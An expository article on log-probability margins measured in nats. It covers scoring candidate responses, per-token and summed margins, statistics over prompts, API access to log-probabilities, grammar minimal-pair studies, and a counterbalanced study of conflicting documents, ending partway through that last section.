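# Log-probability margins in nats as a measure of what language models prefer

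## What a log-probability margin is and how to read it in nats

A log-probability margin compares the probabilities that a language model assigns to two responses to the same prompt. It equals the logarithm of the first response's probability minus the logarithm of the second's, so it is positive when the first response is more probable and negative when the second is. If the logarithms are natural (base e, about 2.718), the margin is measured in nats.

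Researchers use margins to compare responses without having the model write anything, and to track how training, or an intervention on a finished model, shifts it towards a behaviour such as refusing a request. A margin gives more detail than a single written reply. A model that always writes its most probable answer will write "yes" whether "yes" is slightly more probable than "no" or a thousand times more probable, but the margin is much larger in the second case.

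### Scoring a response the model did not write

A language model processes text as a sequence of tokens, which may be whole words, parts of words or single characters. Given the text so far, it assigns every token in its vocabulary a probability of coming next. To produce a reply, software picks a token from this distribution, adds it to the text and runs the model again. It may pick at random in proportion to the probabilities (sampling) or take the most probable token every time (greedy decoding). Both are forms of free generation, in which the model writes its own response.

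Computing a margin requires the probability of a candidate response, a fixed text that the researcher has chosen. The researcher gets it by teacher forcing, which means feeding the model the text and recording the probability it gives each token, given the tokens before it. Suppose the candidate begins with "No" where the model would most likely have written "Yes". The researcher records the probability of "No", and the model then predicts the second token as if it had written "No" itself. The transformer, the usual architecture of language models, can compute all these probabilities in one pass, so scoring a long text takes far less time than generating one.

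The chain rule of probability turns the recorded numbers into the probability of the whole response. For a prompt x and a response y with the tokens y₁ to yₙ,

P(y | x) = P(y₁ | x) × P(y₂ | x, y₁) × … × P(yₙ | x, y₁, …, yₙ₋₁).

Taking logarithms replaces the product with a sum:

log P(y | x) = log P(y₁ | x) + log P(y₂ | x, y₁) + … + log P(yₙ | x, y₁, …, yₙ₋₁).

A response of three tokens with probabilities 0.5, 0.2 and 0.9 has a total probability of 0.09 and a log-probability of −0.69 − 1.61 − 0.11 = −2.41 nats. The log-probability is also easier to handle, since a response of 200 tokens, each with probability 0.5, has a total probability of about 6 × 10⁻⁶¹ but a log-probability of −139 nats.

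The number's meaning depends on what text the prompt and response include. The prompt x is everything that precedes the response, including any system instructions and the formatting that marks whose turn it is in a chat, so changing either one changes the prompt even if the question stays the same. If the response y includes the marker that ends the model's turn, P(y | x) is the probability that the model writes exactly this reply and stops. Without the marker, it is the probability that the reply begins with this text.

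### The margin and its relation to logits

For two candidate responses a and b to the same prompt, the margin is

m = log P(a | x) − log P(b | x) = log [P(a | x) / P(b | x)].

The margin is therefore a log-likelihood ratio, as Li (2026) points out in *Pairwise Reference Alignment as a Model-Level Ordinal Observable*, a statistical treatment of such comparisons. Comparing the response with probability 0.09 to one with probability 0.018 gives a ratio of 5 and a margin of log 5, or 1.61 nats. Swapping the two responses changes only the sign of the margin.

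Any tokens that the two candidates share at the start cancel in the margin, because the model gives them the same probabilities in both. For example, only the last word of "The answer is A" and "The answer is B" contributes to the margin between them. Shared tokens after the first difference generally do not cancel, because the model predicts them from different preceding text.

The simplest case is a pair of single tokens at the same position. Before a model produces probabilities it computes a raw score, the logit, for every token in the vocabulary. The softmax function then turns logits into probabilities: it raises e to the power of each logit and divides by the sum of all the results. Write z(a) for the logit of token a and Z for that sum. Then

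log P(a | x) = z(a) − log Z and log P(b | x) = z(b) − log Z.

Subtracting the log-probability of token b from that of token a cancels log Z, so the margin is the difference of their logits, z(a) − z(b). Every other token in the vocabulary contributes only through Z, so a single-token margin does not depend on how probable those other tokens are.

Temperature is a setting that divides all logits by a constant T before sampling. By the same algebra, a single-token margin m becomes m/T, so a margin of 2 nats grows to 4 at temperature 0.5. This rule fails for longer responses because Z differs between positions, and temperature changes it by a different amount at each. A margin should therefore be reported with its temperature. The current version of vLLM, a widely used program for running open models, takes log-probabilities from the model's raw output before any temperature adjustment, according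 to an answer on the vLLM forum, *Given a completion text for a fixed prompt text, how to calculate*.

### Odds, two-way probabilities and bits

Undoing the logarithm gives the odds of a against b, which are exp(m) to 1. If a and b were the only responses the model could write, the probability of a would be

1 / (1 + exp(−m)),

its two-way probability. To express a margin in bits, the unit that belongs to logarithms of base 2, multiply it by 1.443.

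| Margin (nats) | Odds of a against b | Two-way probability of a | Margin (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1.11 to 1 | 0.525 | 0.14 |
| 0.5 | 1.65 to 1 | 0.622 | 0.72 |
| 1 | 2.72 to 1 | 0.731 | 1.44 |
| 2 | 7.39 to 1 | 0.881 | 2.89 |
| 5 | 148 to 1 | 0.993 | 7.21 |
| 10 | 22,026 to 1 | 0.99995 | 14.43 |

When the margin is negative, the odds favour b. At −2 nats, they are 7.39 to 1. *Words Speak Louder Than Order* (Fitch, 2026), a study of how a small Google model chooses between conflicting documents, sets the bound for a trivial effect at 0.15 nats in either direction, which corresponds to odds of 1.16 to 1.

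Adding a given number of nats to the margin always multiplies the odds by the same factor, but the change in probability depends on the starting margin. A rise from −1 to +1 nat increases the two-way probability from 0.27 to 0.73, while a rise from 5 to 7 nats increases it only from 0.993 to 0.999. Mohammadi (2026), in *Token Noise and the Illusion of Preference*, gives this compression of probabilities near zero and one as a reason to analyse choices in log-odds and to report probabilities only for description.

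Mohammadi's experiments use language models as stand-ins for human survey respondents. Each model had to choose between flight A, at $200 and five hours, and flight B, at $350 and two hours, and answer with one letter. Mohammadi read the probabilities of the tokens "A" and "B" at the first position of the reply and rescaled them to sum to one, which doesn't change their ratio or the margin. For Muse Glimmer, an open model from Meta, the rescaled probability of "A" was 0.438. Adding four invisible characters after the question raised it to 0.531, which moved the margin from −0.25 to +0.12 nats, a margin shift of 0.37. For Google's Gemma 4 12B, adding five blank lines in the same place lowered the probability from 0.915 to 0.593 and the margin from 2.38 to 0.38 nats.

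The second shift, of 2 nats, is more than five times the first, but only the first changed which answer was more probable, because Muse Glimmer's margin started close to zero. A reader needs both the size of a shift and the starting margin to tell whether the answer flipped.

### Summed and per-token margins

The margin defined above is a summed margin, meaning it adds up the log-probabilities of all the tokens in each response. Every token's log-probability is zero or negative, so adding a token never raises the total. For example, suppose two responses have equally predictable tokens, averaging −0.5 nats each. If one has 10 tokens and the other has 40, their log-probabilities are −5 and −20. The summed margin favours the shorter response by 15 nats, or odds of about 3.3 million to 1, solely because of the difference in length.

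A model really is much less likely to produce a particular text of 40 tokens word for word than one of 10 equally predictable tokens. But if a researcher wants to know whether the model tends towards candour or evasion, and the candid answers happen to be longer, the margin will measure length instead.

The usual remedy is the per-token margin, which divides each response's log-probability by its number of tokens before subtracting. In the example, the per-token margin is zero. Li considers it often more suitable for responses of different lengths. Li used it to test eight Qwen2.5 models on RewardBench, a set of prompts, each with a preferred and a rejected response.

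Once the margin is divided by length, it can no longer be read directly as the odds between two responses. The exponential of a response's average log-probability is the geometric mean of its token probabilities, and the exponential of a per-token margin is the ratio of two such means, so it compares how predictable a typical token is in each response. Suppose two responses of 100 tokens each have a per-token margin of 0.35 nats, the average for the largest instruction-tuned model that Li tested. In the table, 0.35 nats corresponds to odds of 1.42 to 1, but the summed margin is 100 times larger, or 35 nats, and the odds between the responses are about 10¹⁵ to 1. This multiplication works only when the responses have equal lengths. Otherwise, the per-token margin alone does not determine the odds, or even which response is more probable.

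Dividing by the number of tokens does not completely remove the influence of length. For example, a 10-token response with a total log-probability of −8 nats averages −0.8 per token. If we add 20 tokens of stock phrasing that the model predicts with near certainty, at −0.05 nats each, the total falls to −9 but the average rises to −0.3. The padded response therefore looks worse by total and much better by average. A margin of "0.5 nats" can't be interpreted without knowing which measure produced it, and it helps to report both when the responses differ in length.

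### Candidate mass

Both kinds of margin compare the candidates only with each other. Candidate mass is the total probability the model gives to the candidates, out of everything it could write. Suppose a user asks for a bread recipe, and a researcher scores two candidate replies, "I refuse" and "I obey". The model gives the first a probability of 2 × 10⁻⁶ and the second 1 × 10⁻⁷. The ratio is 20, the margin is 3.0 nats, and the two-way probability of "I refuse" is 0.95. The candidate mass is only 2.1 × 10⁻⁶, so the model would write one of these replies about once in 480,000 attempts. The rest of the time it would write something else, presumably a recipe.

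On another prompt, the two candidates might have probabilities of 0.90 and 0.045. The margin is again 3.0 nats, but the candidate mass is 0.945, so the margin describes nearly all of the model's behavior on this prompt. No statistic computed from margins alone can distinguish these prompts. For short candidates, researchers can add the two probabilities, which come from the same scoring run as the margin, and report the sum. They use instructions such as "answer with a single letter" partly to keep that sum high.

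Long candidates are harder to interpret because any specific 200-token answer has a minute probability, even one that is typical of the model, which could phrase the same answer in many other ways. A tiny candidate mass is therefore little evidence about whether the model would write something of that kind. The margin compares two specific answers, and only free generation can show whether they represent the kinds of behaviour under study. Li cautions that likelihood also depends on how common a phrase is, its style and formatting, and how the text splits into tokens, so a response can be more likely without being more useful, safer or more correct.

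### Describing a set of margins

Researchers seldom rely on one prompt. They score candidates for many prompts and then summarise the results, and the choice of summary can change the conclusion. Suppose eight prompts give these margins, in nats, for a candid reply over an evasive one:

+6, +5, +4, +4, +3, +2, +1, −9

The mean margin is 2.0 nats, which measures the average strength of the preference. Every nat counts equally, so the one prompt at −9 pulls the mean down from 3.6, the average of the other seven. The exponential of the mean, 7.4, is the geometric mean of the eight odds. The arithmetic mean of the odds is 86, mostly because of the two largest margins, so an "average odds" figure needs a label saying which mean it is.

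The median, 3.5, is the margin on a middling prompt. It would stay at 3.5 if the −9 were −1 or −90. The positive fraction, the share of prompts with a margin above zero, is 7/8. It gives how often the candid reply is the more probable one and disregards by how much, so a lead of 0.01 nats counts the same as a lead of 6. The sample standard deviation, 4.7, describes how far the prompts differ from one another, and with a mean of 2.0 it is a warning that the mean describes few of them well. The extremes are +6 and −9. The minimum identifies the prompt on which the evasive reply leads by about 8,100 to 1, which someone worried about evasion would want to read before anything else. (How far the lowest margin in a sample can forecast still lower ones is a problem of its own, and a later section takes it up.)

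Converting to probabilities before or after averaging also gives different results. A prompt with the mean margin of 2.0 would have a two-way probability of 0.88, but the mean of the eight two-way probabilities is 0.81. The gap comes from the compression described earlier. At +4 and above the candid reply is already close to certain, so the large positive margins add almost nothing in probability, while the prompt at −9 lowers the mean by nearly an eighth. If one of the eight prompts is picked at random and the model is restricted to the two candidates, it will produce the candid reply 81% of the time. If the −9 were a −1, the mean margin would rise from 2.0 to 3.0, but the mean two-way probability would rise only from 0.81 to 0.85.

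Li's results include two models with about the same positive fraction but different mean margins, so reporting only the fraction would have hidden the difference. On 5,120 RewardBench pairs, the 7-billion-parameter base model gave the preferred response the higher per-token score in 72.6% of pairs, and the instruction-tuned 3-billion-parameter model did so in 72.3%, a difference well within the uncertainty. The mean per-token margin was 0.20 nats for the base model and 0.27 nats for the instruction-tuned model, with confidence intervals that do not overlap.

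Li warns that log-probability margins can have heavy tails, in which a few rare tokens or very unlikely sequences dominate the average, and suggests clipping, robust means or showing the whole distribution. Capping the eight margins at 5 nats in either direction changes the −9 to −5 and the +6 to +5, which raises the mean from 2.0 to about 2.4. A report that gives a clipped mean should therefore state the clipping rule. If the −9 marks the behaviour of interest, clipping removes the evidence of how strong it is.

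### Spread across prompts and uncertainty about the mean

The standard deviation of 4.7 nats measures how much the margin varies across the eight prompts. To measure how precisely those prompts estimate the mean of the population they came from, we usually use the standard error, which is the standard deviation divided by the square root of the number of prompts. Here it is 4.7/√8, or 1.7 nats. A conventional 95% interval for the mean runs from about −1.9 to +5.9, so we can't conclude from these data that the average margin is positive. With 800 prompts and the same standard deviation, the standard error would drop to 0.17 nats, but some prompts would still have margins far below zero. Error bars on a chart of mean margins usually show the standard error or an interval built from it. A reader who mistakes them for the range of the model's behaviour will think it far more uniform than it is.

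Estimating the positive fraction also takes many prompts. Li applies Hoeffding's inequality, a bound that holds for any distribution of values between fixed limits, and finds that 738 independent pairs are enough to estimate the fraction to within 0.05 with 95% confidence, and 4,612 to within 0.02. With eight prompts, the same bound allows an error of 0.48. For the mean margin, the required number grows with the square of the range. If margins could range from −9 to +6, a span of 15 nats, keeping the error to at most 1 nat would take 415 prompts. These figures are conservative, as resampling Li's data gave intervals about a third narrower than the bound.

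In that resampling method, called the bootstrap, the researcher draws prompts at random from the set, putting each one back before the next draw, until the new set is as large as the old one. The researcher computes the mean of the new set, repeats this thousands of times and takes the range that holds the middle 95% of the means. The method relies on the original sample containing the kinds of prompt that matter. About a third of resamples from the eight margins above will leave out the −9, and if the original sample had missed it, every resample would have missed it too.

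The sampling unit is the prompt, because the chance variation comes from which prompts are drawn. A model's probabilities are a fixed function of the exact text, as Mohammadi stresses, so scoring the same prompt a hundred times gives the same margin each time, apart from hardware rounding. The tokens of a response can't serve as separate observations either, because they depend on each other.

The proper unit of analysis is often larger than one prompt. If a researcher writes eight questions and puts each in ten paraphrases, there are 80 margins but only eight questions. When the margins for a question's paraphrases are positively correlated, treating all 80 as independent can understate the standard error by a factor of up to √10, or about 3.2. Fitch handled this correctly by putting each of 13 word pairs through four versions of every test, combining the four into one estimate per pair,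 and then resampling the 13 pairs. None of these methods corrects for drawing prompts from the wrong population. A mean over trivia questions may be very precise and still be no guide to medical ones.

### Who can compute a margin

Computing a margin requires the log-probabilities of tokens that the researcher supplies. Anyone who runs an open-weight model, one whose parameters the developer has published, can read them for any text. In vLLM, the `prompt_logprobs` option returns the log-probability of every token in the input. *What is the purpose of prompt logprobs?*, a thread on the vLLM forum, includes an answer explaining that this lets users score completions without generating any. Researchers need this access to score candidates of several tokens. Published weights also keep a result reproducible, whereas a company can change or retire a model that it serves only over the internet.

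Hosted services usually return log-probabilities only for the tokens the model has just written and a short list of the most probable alternatives at each position. Together AI, which hosts models for other developers, returns up to 20 alternatives per token. A researcher can compute the margin between two single tokens if both are listed. If one is missing, the researcher learns only that its probability is no higher than that of the last token listed. The researcher can't use this method to score a long candidate response that the model did not write.

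In late 2026, access to log-probabilities is patchy among the large closed developers. OpenAI's developer guide, *Using GPT-6*, instructs developers to remove log-probability options from requests unless reasoning effort is set to "none". GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.1 Sol don't have that setting, so their margins can't be read. GPT-6.1 Terra, GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna do. A margin read at that setting describes the model's immediate answer, which may differ from its answer after reasoning.

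Official support can also be unreliable. In a thread on OpenAI's forum, *GPT 5.2 LogProbs support removed?*, users tested the preceding generation with reasoning switched off. GPT-5.1 through GPT-5.4 all returned the log-probability of the token they had written, but GPT-5.2, GPT-5.3-Codex and GPT-5.4 produced server errors when a user asked for two or more alternatives. Users couldn't calculate a margin from the single log-probability because a margin is the difference between two. The request later worked on GPT-5.4 but still failed on its smaller version, GPT-5.4 mini.

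Google has reduced access to log-probabilities. *Unlock Gemini's reasoning* (Dong, 2025) announced them for Gemini models on Google's cloud platform in July 2025. J_Kvt later asked on Google's developer forum, in *Missing logprobs support in the newest Gemini models (3.1 Pro, 3.6 Flash)*, why the feature worked with Gemini 2.5 Flash but not with newer models. The reply was that Gemini 3.x models intentionally no longer return log-probabilities. Anthropic offers a layer that lets developers send requests written for OpenAI's software to its Claude models, but the layer ignores any request for log-probabilities and always leaves their field empty, according to Anthropic's *OpenAI SDK compatibility*.

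For a closed model, one can still estimate a single-token margin by sampling. Mohammadi suggests restricting the reply to the two letters, asking many times and counting. Imposing the restriction through a required output format adds text to the prompt, which may change the margin being measured. The counts also become uninformative when margins are large. With 100 samples and a true two-way probability of 0.9, the estimated margin has a standard error of about 0.33 nats, which is tolerable. At a true margin of 5 nats, the less likely letter has a probability of 0.0067, and about half the time 100 samples will not include it. The estimated margin is then infinite, and the sample cannot distinguish a true margin of 5 nats from one of 10.

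## Grammar tests: why the two candidates must be matched

Researchers who study what language models learn about grammar have used margins for about a decade. They take a correct sentence, change it just enough to break one rule, and compare the probabilities that a model gives to the two versions. For example, "The key to the cabinets is on the table" becomes ungrammatical if "is" changes to "are". Two texts that differ only in the feature under test are called a minimal pair. In grammar tests, the candidates are whole sentences, usually scored without a prompt. The margin is the log-probability of the correct sentence minus that of the incorrect one.

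Linzen, Dupoux and Goldberg made such comparisons in 2016 to test whether LSTMs, a type of neural network that predates the transformer, learn grammatical dependencies such as subject-verb agreement. Marvin and Linzen applied the method to more constructions in 2018. In 2020, Warstadt and colleagues released the Benchmark of Linguistic Minimal Pairs (BLiMP), which has 67,000 pairs, according to *Extending Minimal Pairs with Ordinal Surprisal Curves and Entropy Across Applied Domains* (Katz, 2026). The pairs are divided into 67 sets of 1,000, called paradigms. Each paradigm tests one contrast, using sentences that a program generated from templates. A model's accuracy on BLiMP is the share of pairs in which it gives the correct sentence the higher probability, which is the fraction of margins that are positive.

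A low probability doesn't show that a sentence is ungrammatical, because grammatical sentences can be improbable too. Noam Chomsky's classic example from 1957, "Colorless green ideas sleep furiously", follows the rules of English, but hardly anyone would have had occasion to write it.

### How the message cancels

In January 2026, Hu, Wilcox and colleagues, in *What Can String Probability Tell Us About Grammaticality?*, published a formal argument for using pairs. In their account, the probability of a sentence depends on the message that someone wants to convey and on whether that person puts it into words correctly. Write μ for a message, since m already stands for the margin, and let g be 1 if the wording is correct and 0 if it contains an error. The probability of a sentence s is then

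P(s) = Σ P(μ) × P(g | μ) × P(s | μ, g),

where the sum runs over all messages and both values of g. To keep the mathematics simple, Hu and colleagues assume that each message has exactly one correct sentence. "Sam gave presents to the children" and "Sam gave the children presents" therefore count as two messages. A sentence is grammatical if it is the correct sentence for some message.

Suppose that people make an error with a small probability ε, which is about the same for every message, and that they could make any of K different errors. A grammatical sentence s, with message μ*, nearly always comes from someone who meant μ* and made no mistake. Its probability is therefore

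P(s) ≈ (1 − ε) × P(μ*).

An ungrammatical sentence s′ can only come from an error. Because errors are rare, almost all of its probability comes from messages whose correct sentences are a single error away. If P(near) is the total probability of those messages,

P(s′) ≈ (1 − ε) × (ε/K) × P(near).

Taking logarithms and subtracting gives

margin ≈ log P(μ*) − log P(near) + log(K/ε).

In a well-matched pair, s′ is a garbled version of s, and μ* accounts for most of P(near). The first two terms then nearly cancel, which leaves log(K/ε), the contribution of the error. If people make errors 1% of the time and there are ten possible errors, the margin is log 1,000, or 6.9 nats. The margin would be the same for a remark about the weather and for Chomsky's sentence about green ideas, although the probabilities of the two messages differ enormously. The cancellation is only approximate because other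 messages may also be one error away from s′, and because people make more errors with some messages than with others.

The message terms do not cancel if the two sentences have unrelated messages. If the ungrammatical sentence conveys something 10,000 times more probable, the margin in the example falls by 9.2 nats, from +6.9 to −2.3. Hu and colleagues compare "Cordelia went to the store herself" with the ungrammatical "He went to the store herself". A model could reasonably give the second a higher probability because people write "he" far more often than "Cordelia". That result would be poor evidence that the model had failed to learn how "herself" works.

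Two candidates that differ by only one word can still be poorly matched. Hu and colleagues consider the eight strings that begin with "The" or "A", continue with "moon" or "moons", and end with "emerge" or "emerges". Only "The moon emerges", "A moon emerges" and "The moons emerge" are grammatical. GPT-2, a small OpenAI model from 2019, gives these three a higher average log-probability than the other five. But it gives "The moons emerge" a lower probability than the ungrammatical "The moon emerge".

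The formula explains how an ungrammatical sentence can be more probable than a grammatical one. "The moon emerge" is one error away from both "The moons emerge" and "The moon emerges". People on Earth write about one moon much more often than about several, so P(near), the probability of the message about one moon, is far larger than the probability of the message about several. That difference can outweigh the low probability of the error. Comparing "The moon emerge" with "The moon emerges" avoids the problem because the grammatical sentence expresses the more common message. A margin measures the intended feature only to the extent that the two candidates match in every other respect that affects their probability.

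### Tests in English and Chinese

Hu and colleagues derived three predictions from this account and tested them on about 280,000 pairs. For English they used GPT-2 and Llama-3-70B, an open model from Meta with more than 500 times as many parameters. For Chinese they used a version of GPT-2 trained on Chinese text and a smaller Llama-3 model adapted to Chinese.

If both sentences in a pair get most of their probability from the same message, their log-probabilities should rise and fall together across pairs. The researchers found a strong positive correlation across models, datasets and both languages. They also expected the correlation to be weaker for pairs whose sentences differed more in meaning. They measured this difference with sentence embeddings, which are lists of numbers that a separate model produces so that sentences with similar meanings get similar lists. The correlation was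 generally weaker when the embeddings were less similar.

They also predicted that margins would track human judgements. Once the message has cancelled, both the margin and the gap between people's ratings of the two sentences should depend mainly on the error. Native speakers had already used a seven-point scale to rate examples from the journal *Linguistic Inquiry* and from a Chinese syntax textbook. Some of these examples were not well matched, and one English pair set a sentence about falling apples against "The submarine emerged an abrupt emergence". Hu and colleagues therefore discarded roughly the quarter of pairs whose wording differed most.

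In the remaining pairs, larger margins went with larger gaps in human ratings in both languages. As predicted, this correlation was weaker for English pairs that were less closely matched, but there was no clear sign of this in the Chinese data. The Chinese data were a weaker test because they had 213 pairs, compared with 1,883 in English, and those pairs varied less in how closely they matched.

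The last prediction was that probability might separate grammatical from ungrammatical sentences poorly when they weren't compared in pairs. Hu and colleagues pooled sentences from five English collections and calculated how often a randomly chosen grammatical sentence scored higher than a randomly chosen ungrammatical one. This measure, called the area under the curve (AUC), is 0.5 if the score is no better than chance and 1 if it separates the groups perfectly. No score had an AUC above 0.75, including those that corrected for sentence length or word frequency. On the original minimal pairs, accuracy was about 80%.

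An AUC is the fraction of margins that are positive when every grammatical sentence is compared with every ungrammatical one, counting ties as half. The two figures therefore measure the same quantity, one with matching and one without, although the pooled set also included sentences that were never part of a minimal pair.

### Should there be a threshold?

Leivada, Günther and Dentella (2024), in *Reply to Hu et al*, objected to testing models only on pairs, because people can judge a single sentence without seeing an alternative. They argued that if probability reflects a model's knowledge of grammar, some threshold should separate grammatical sentences from ungrammatical ones. They searched for the best threshold in data from two GPT-3 models, but it classified only 60% of sentences correctly for one model and 58% for the other.

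Hu and colleagues reply that such overlap would occur even if a model had learned the grammar, because a grammatical sentence can have an improbable message. Sentence length alone also rules out a perfect threshold. Grammatical sentences have no maximum length, so there are infinitely many of them, and their probabilities cannot add up to more than 1. If a model gives any ungrammatical sentence a probability above zero, infinitely many grammatical sentences must be less probable than it.

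Leivada, Montero and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Model probabilities cannot reliably distinguish between possible and impossible language*, argue that a test in which every pair contains a grammatical error cannot show that a fall in probability is specific to grammar. They compare this to judging how salty food is from people's facial expressions. Disgust will match the amount of salt if only the salt varies, but too much oregano can also cause disgust.

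Their experiment therefore included other kinds of oddity. They wrote 50 ordinary sentences, such as "John was craving a glass of cold water", and made four variants of each. In this example, the ending became "cold beer" (less frequent), "water cold" (ungrammatical), "cold tears" (odd in practice) or "cold laptops" (odd in meaning). They measured how much each change lowered the sentence's log-probability in eight models.

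In all eight models, endings like "cold laptops" lowered probability significantly more than ungrammatical endings like "water cold", which should have caused the largest fall if probability mainly reflected grammar. The average difference ranged from 2.3 to 4.7 bits, or 1.6 to 3.3 nats, based on the base-2 logarithms in the study's definition. Endings like "cold tears" did not differ significantly from the ungrammatical ones in seven models and caused a larger fall in the eighth.

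These results are consistent with Hu and colleagues' formula, since "cold laptops" replaces a common message with a very improbable one. Both groups accept that many things besides grammar affect a sentence's probability. Leivada and colleagues conclude that probability is too blunt a measure of grammatical knowledge, while Hu and colleagues conclude that it can be informative if the pairs control for the message. On either view, the size of a margin does not identify its cause, so the researcher has to rule out other causes when choosing the candidates.

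In *Implicit Representations of Grammaticality in Language Models*, Wang, Qiu and colleagues (2026) investigated whether models' internal activations represent grammaticality as something distinct from probability. They took 50,000 sentences from books and other texts and made faulty copies by inserting, deleting or shuffling tokens. They then trained a linear classifier to distinguish the originals from the copies using a model's activations.

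On English grammar benchmarks, the classifier separated unpaired grammatical and ungrammatical sentences better than log-probability did, but it was worse at telling plausible sentences from implausible ones. It also worked to some extent in other languages, though it was trained only on English. With activations from Google's Gemma-2-9B, it achieved an AUC of 0.83 on a Swedish test, compared with 0.66 for log-probability per token. A model may therefore have information about grammaticality even if a threshold on sentence probability separates the two kinds of sentence poorly, so that failure is only weak evidence that the information is missing.

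### Rare words and stable margins

A matched pair should cancel the effect of word frequency, among other influences. To test this, White and Arase (2026) rebuilt all 67 BLiMP paradigms in *FreqBLiMP*, using nouns, verbs and adjectives from three frequency bands. Each band has 67,000 pairs, 1,000 per paradigm. Words in the most common band occur roughly 3 to 300 times per million words of English, and those in the middle band 0.25 to 1.6 times. Words in the rarest band occur once in every 6 to 60 million words.

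One pair with common words is "Andrea isn't avoided by Irene" and the same sentence with "responded" instead of "avoided". The equivalent pair with rare words replaces "lugged" with "lolled" in "These enterprisers were lugged by the gasman". In both pairs, the ungrammatical sentence puts a verb that cannot take a direct object into the passive.

Rare words made the sentences much less probable. When White and Arase grouped the correct sentences into finer frequency bins, log-probability per word was on average 2.58 lower in the least frequent bin than in the most frequent. If the logarithms are natural, as is usual, that is about 20 nats for a typical sentence of eight words. But the mean margin between correct and incorrect sentences changed by at most 0.24 nats from one outer band to the other, and accuracy fell by 0.6 to 2.6 percentage points.

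| Base model | Accuracy, common words | Accuracy, rarest words | Mean margin, common words | Mean margin, rarest words |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 4 E4B | 78.3% | 76.4% | 2.83 | 2.74 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 78.6% | 76.0% | 2.86 | 2.62 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 75.7% | 73.9% | 2.34 | 2.12 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 75.9% | 74.5% | 2.36 | 2.28 |
| Mistral 7B | 78.5% | 77.7% | 2.73 | 2.81 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 78.1% | 77.5% | 2.95 | 3.05 |
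| Qwen2.5 72B | 77.3% | 75.7% | 2.81 | 2.71 |

A sentence about enterprisers and a gasman is improbable whether or not it is grammatical, so most of the penalty for rare words applies to both candidates and cancels, as Hu and colleagues describe. Rare words also split into more tokens, raising the average from 9.7 to 14.0 per sentence. The extra tokens did not explain the small decline in accuracy, which persisted when White and Arase compared common and rare pairs with similar token counts.

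The mean margin and accuracy do not always change in the same direction. For Mistral 7B and Qwen2.5 7B, the mean margin rose slightly with rare words while accuracy fell. The mismatch is much larger between the base and instruction-tuned versions of Gemma 4 31B. In the rarest band, their mean margins are almost equal, at 2.62 and 2.58 nats, but their accuracies are 76.0% and 58.3%. The instruction-tuned model has many more negative margins, so its positive margins must be larger or its negative ones smaller, on average, to give nearly the same mean.

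The instruction-tuned model judged grammar better than the base model when White and Arase asked it directly. They gave it one sentence at a time, asked whether the sentence was grammatically acceptable, and compared the probabilities of "Yes" for the two sentences in each pair. By this measure, its accuracy averaged 88.3% across the three bands, compared with 81.1% for the base model. They suggest that the probability a tuned model gives a sentence outside any conversation may partly reflect its training on dialogue.

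### What the average conceals

A small average change in accuracy can result from large changes that offset one another. The table gives the mean accuracy of the seven base models on five paradigms, with an example pair for each.

| Contrast | Example of correct and incorrect versions | Common words | Rarest words |
|---|---|---|---|
| Verbs that allow a passive | "These enterprisers were lugged/lolled by the gasman" | 80.4% | 65.8% |
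| Which noun "herself" refers to | "Every songster imagines a bhikkhuni edifies herself", against the same sentence with the two nouns swapped | 66.4% | 55.6% |
| Gender of a reflexive pronoun | "Every opa isn't slicing himself/itself" | 97.4% | 90.1% |
| Verb agreement across a relative clause | "A yokel that nationalizes the maskers chafes/chafe" | 66.3% | 74.7% |
| Number of a reflexive pronoun after a relative clause | "The bambinos who are slating the nightie weren't denuding themselves/itself" | 81.0% | 90.4% |

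Accuracy fell most where the answer depends on facts about particular words. For example, "lug" takes an object and "loll" does not, a bhikkhuni is a Buddhist nun, and an opa is a grandfather. In the paradigms where accuracy improved, word endings or pronoun forms are enough to determine the answer, even if the words are unfamiliar.

White and Arase suggest that common words can also mislead a model. One pair with common words begins "This lieutenant who had shoved most sergeants" and continues with "has" or "have". The correct verb is "has", but "sergeants have" is a common sequence, which raises the probability of "have". The rare-word version has "zombis" in place of "sergeants", so the misleading sequence is less common.

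Models have low accuracy on some paradigms even when the words are common. In one, the seven models gave the correct sentence a higher probability in only 13.5% of pairs on average, a weakness that is not visible in an overall accuracy of about 77%. This paradigm tests whether a clause with a missing object should begin with a question word or with "that", as in "Nina learned what the men bought" and "Nina learned that the men bought". The low score may partly reflect a mismatch between the candidates, because "that" is very common after verbs like "learned". The higher probability of "that" could outweigh the penalty for the missing object, which becomes apparent only at the end of the sentence.

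The test items also became less clear as the words became rarer. Three native speakers judged 720 pairs, most of them from paradigms in which the models did worse with rare words. In those paradigms, the speakers could not decide in 15.6% of responses with common words and 32.5% with the rarest. When they did decide, they chose the intended sentence 97.7% of the time with common words and 87.7% with the rarest.

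White and Arase then kept only the pairs for which at least two speakers had chosen the intended sentence. The models' decline in these paradigms, measured by the yes/no question, shrank from 6.7 to 4.2 percentage points. Unclear items therefore account for some of the apparent loss of grammatical knowledge, but probably not all of it.

Matching is harder outside grammar tests, because the candidates may be whole answers with few words in common. If researchers cannot remove an unwanted difference from each pair, they can sometimes arrange the comparisons so that its effects cancel across the full set.

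## Two conflicting documents: separating word preference, order and framing

Counterbalancing means running every combination of unwanted factors so that their effects cancel in the average. In September 2026, Fitch used it to study how a language model chooses between two documents that contradict each other. Many systems search a collection of files and paste the results into the prompt, which can put an old guideline next to a newer message that overrides it.

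The model was Gemma 4 E4B, which Google DeepMind built to run on phones and laptops. It has 4.5 billion "effective" parameters, or 8 billion including its lookup tables. Fitch used the pre-trained version, which lacks the further training that turns a model into an assistant.

Each prompt contained two short documents that recommended different words, followed by a question about which word to use. In a simplified example, the documents are "Official Guideline: Use Agile" and "Team Update: Use Waterfall". Agile and Waterfall are rival methods of managing projects. Each word is a single token, so Fitch could read the margin between them at the start of the answer. Here a positive margin means that "Waterfall" is more probable.

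That margin combines several influences. The model may give one word a higher probability whatever the documents contain (word preference). It may favour the word in the first or the last document (serial position). Its probabilities may also depend on how a document is described, for example as official or as new (source framing).

### Four versions of each prompt

To separate these influences, Fitch tested each pair of words in four versions of the prompt, swapping the order of the documents and the word each recommended. The margins in this table are invented.

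| Version | First document | Second document | Margin for "Waterfall" (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|
| e₁ | Guideline: Agile | Update: Waterfall | +2.1 |
| e₂ | Update: Waterfall | Guideline: Agile | +2.5 |
| e₃ | Guideline: Waterfall | Update: Agile | +1.1 |
| e₄ | Update: Agile | Guideline: Waterfall | +0.3 |

Fitch combines the four margins into four contrasts:

- word preference = (e₁ + e₂ + e₃ + e₄)/4 = +1.5
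- source framing = (e₁ + e₂ − e₃ − e₄)/4 = +0.8
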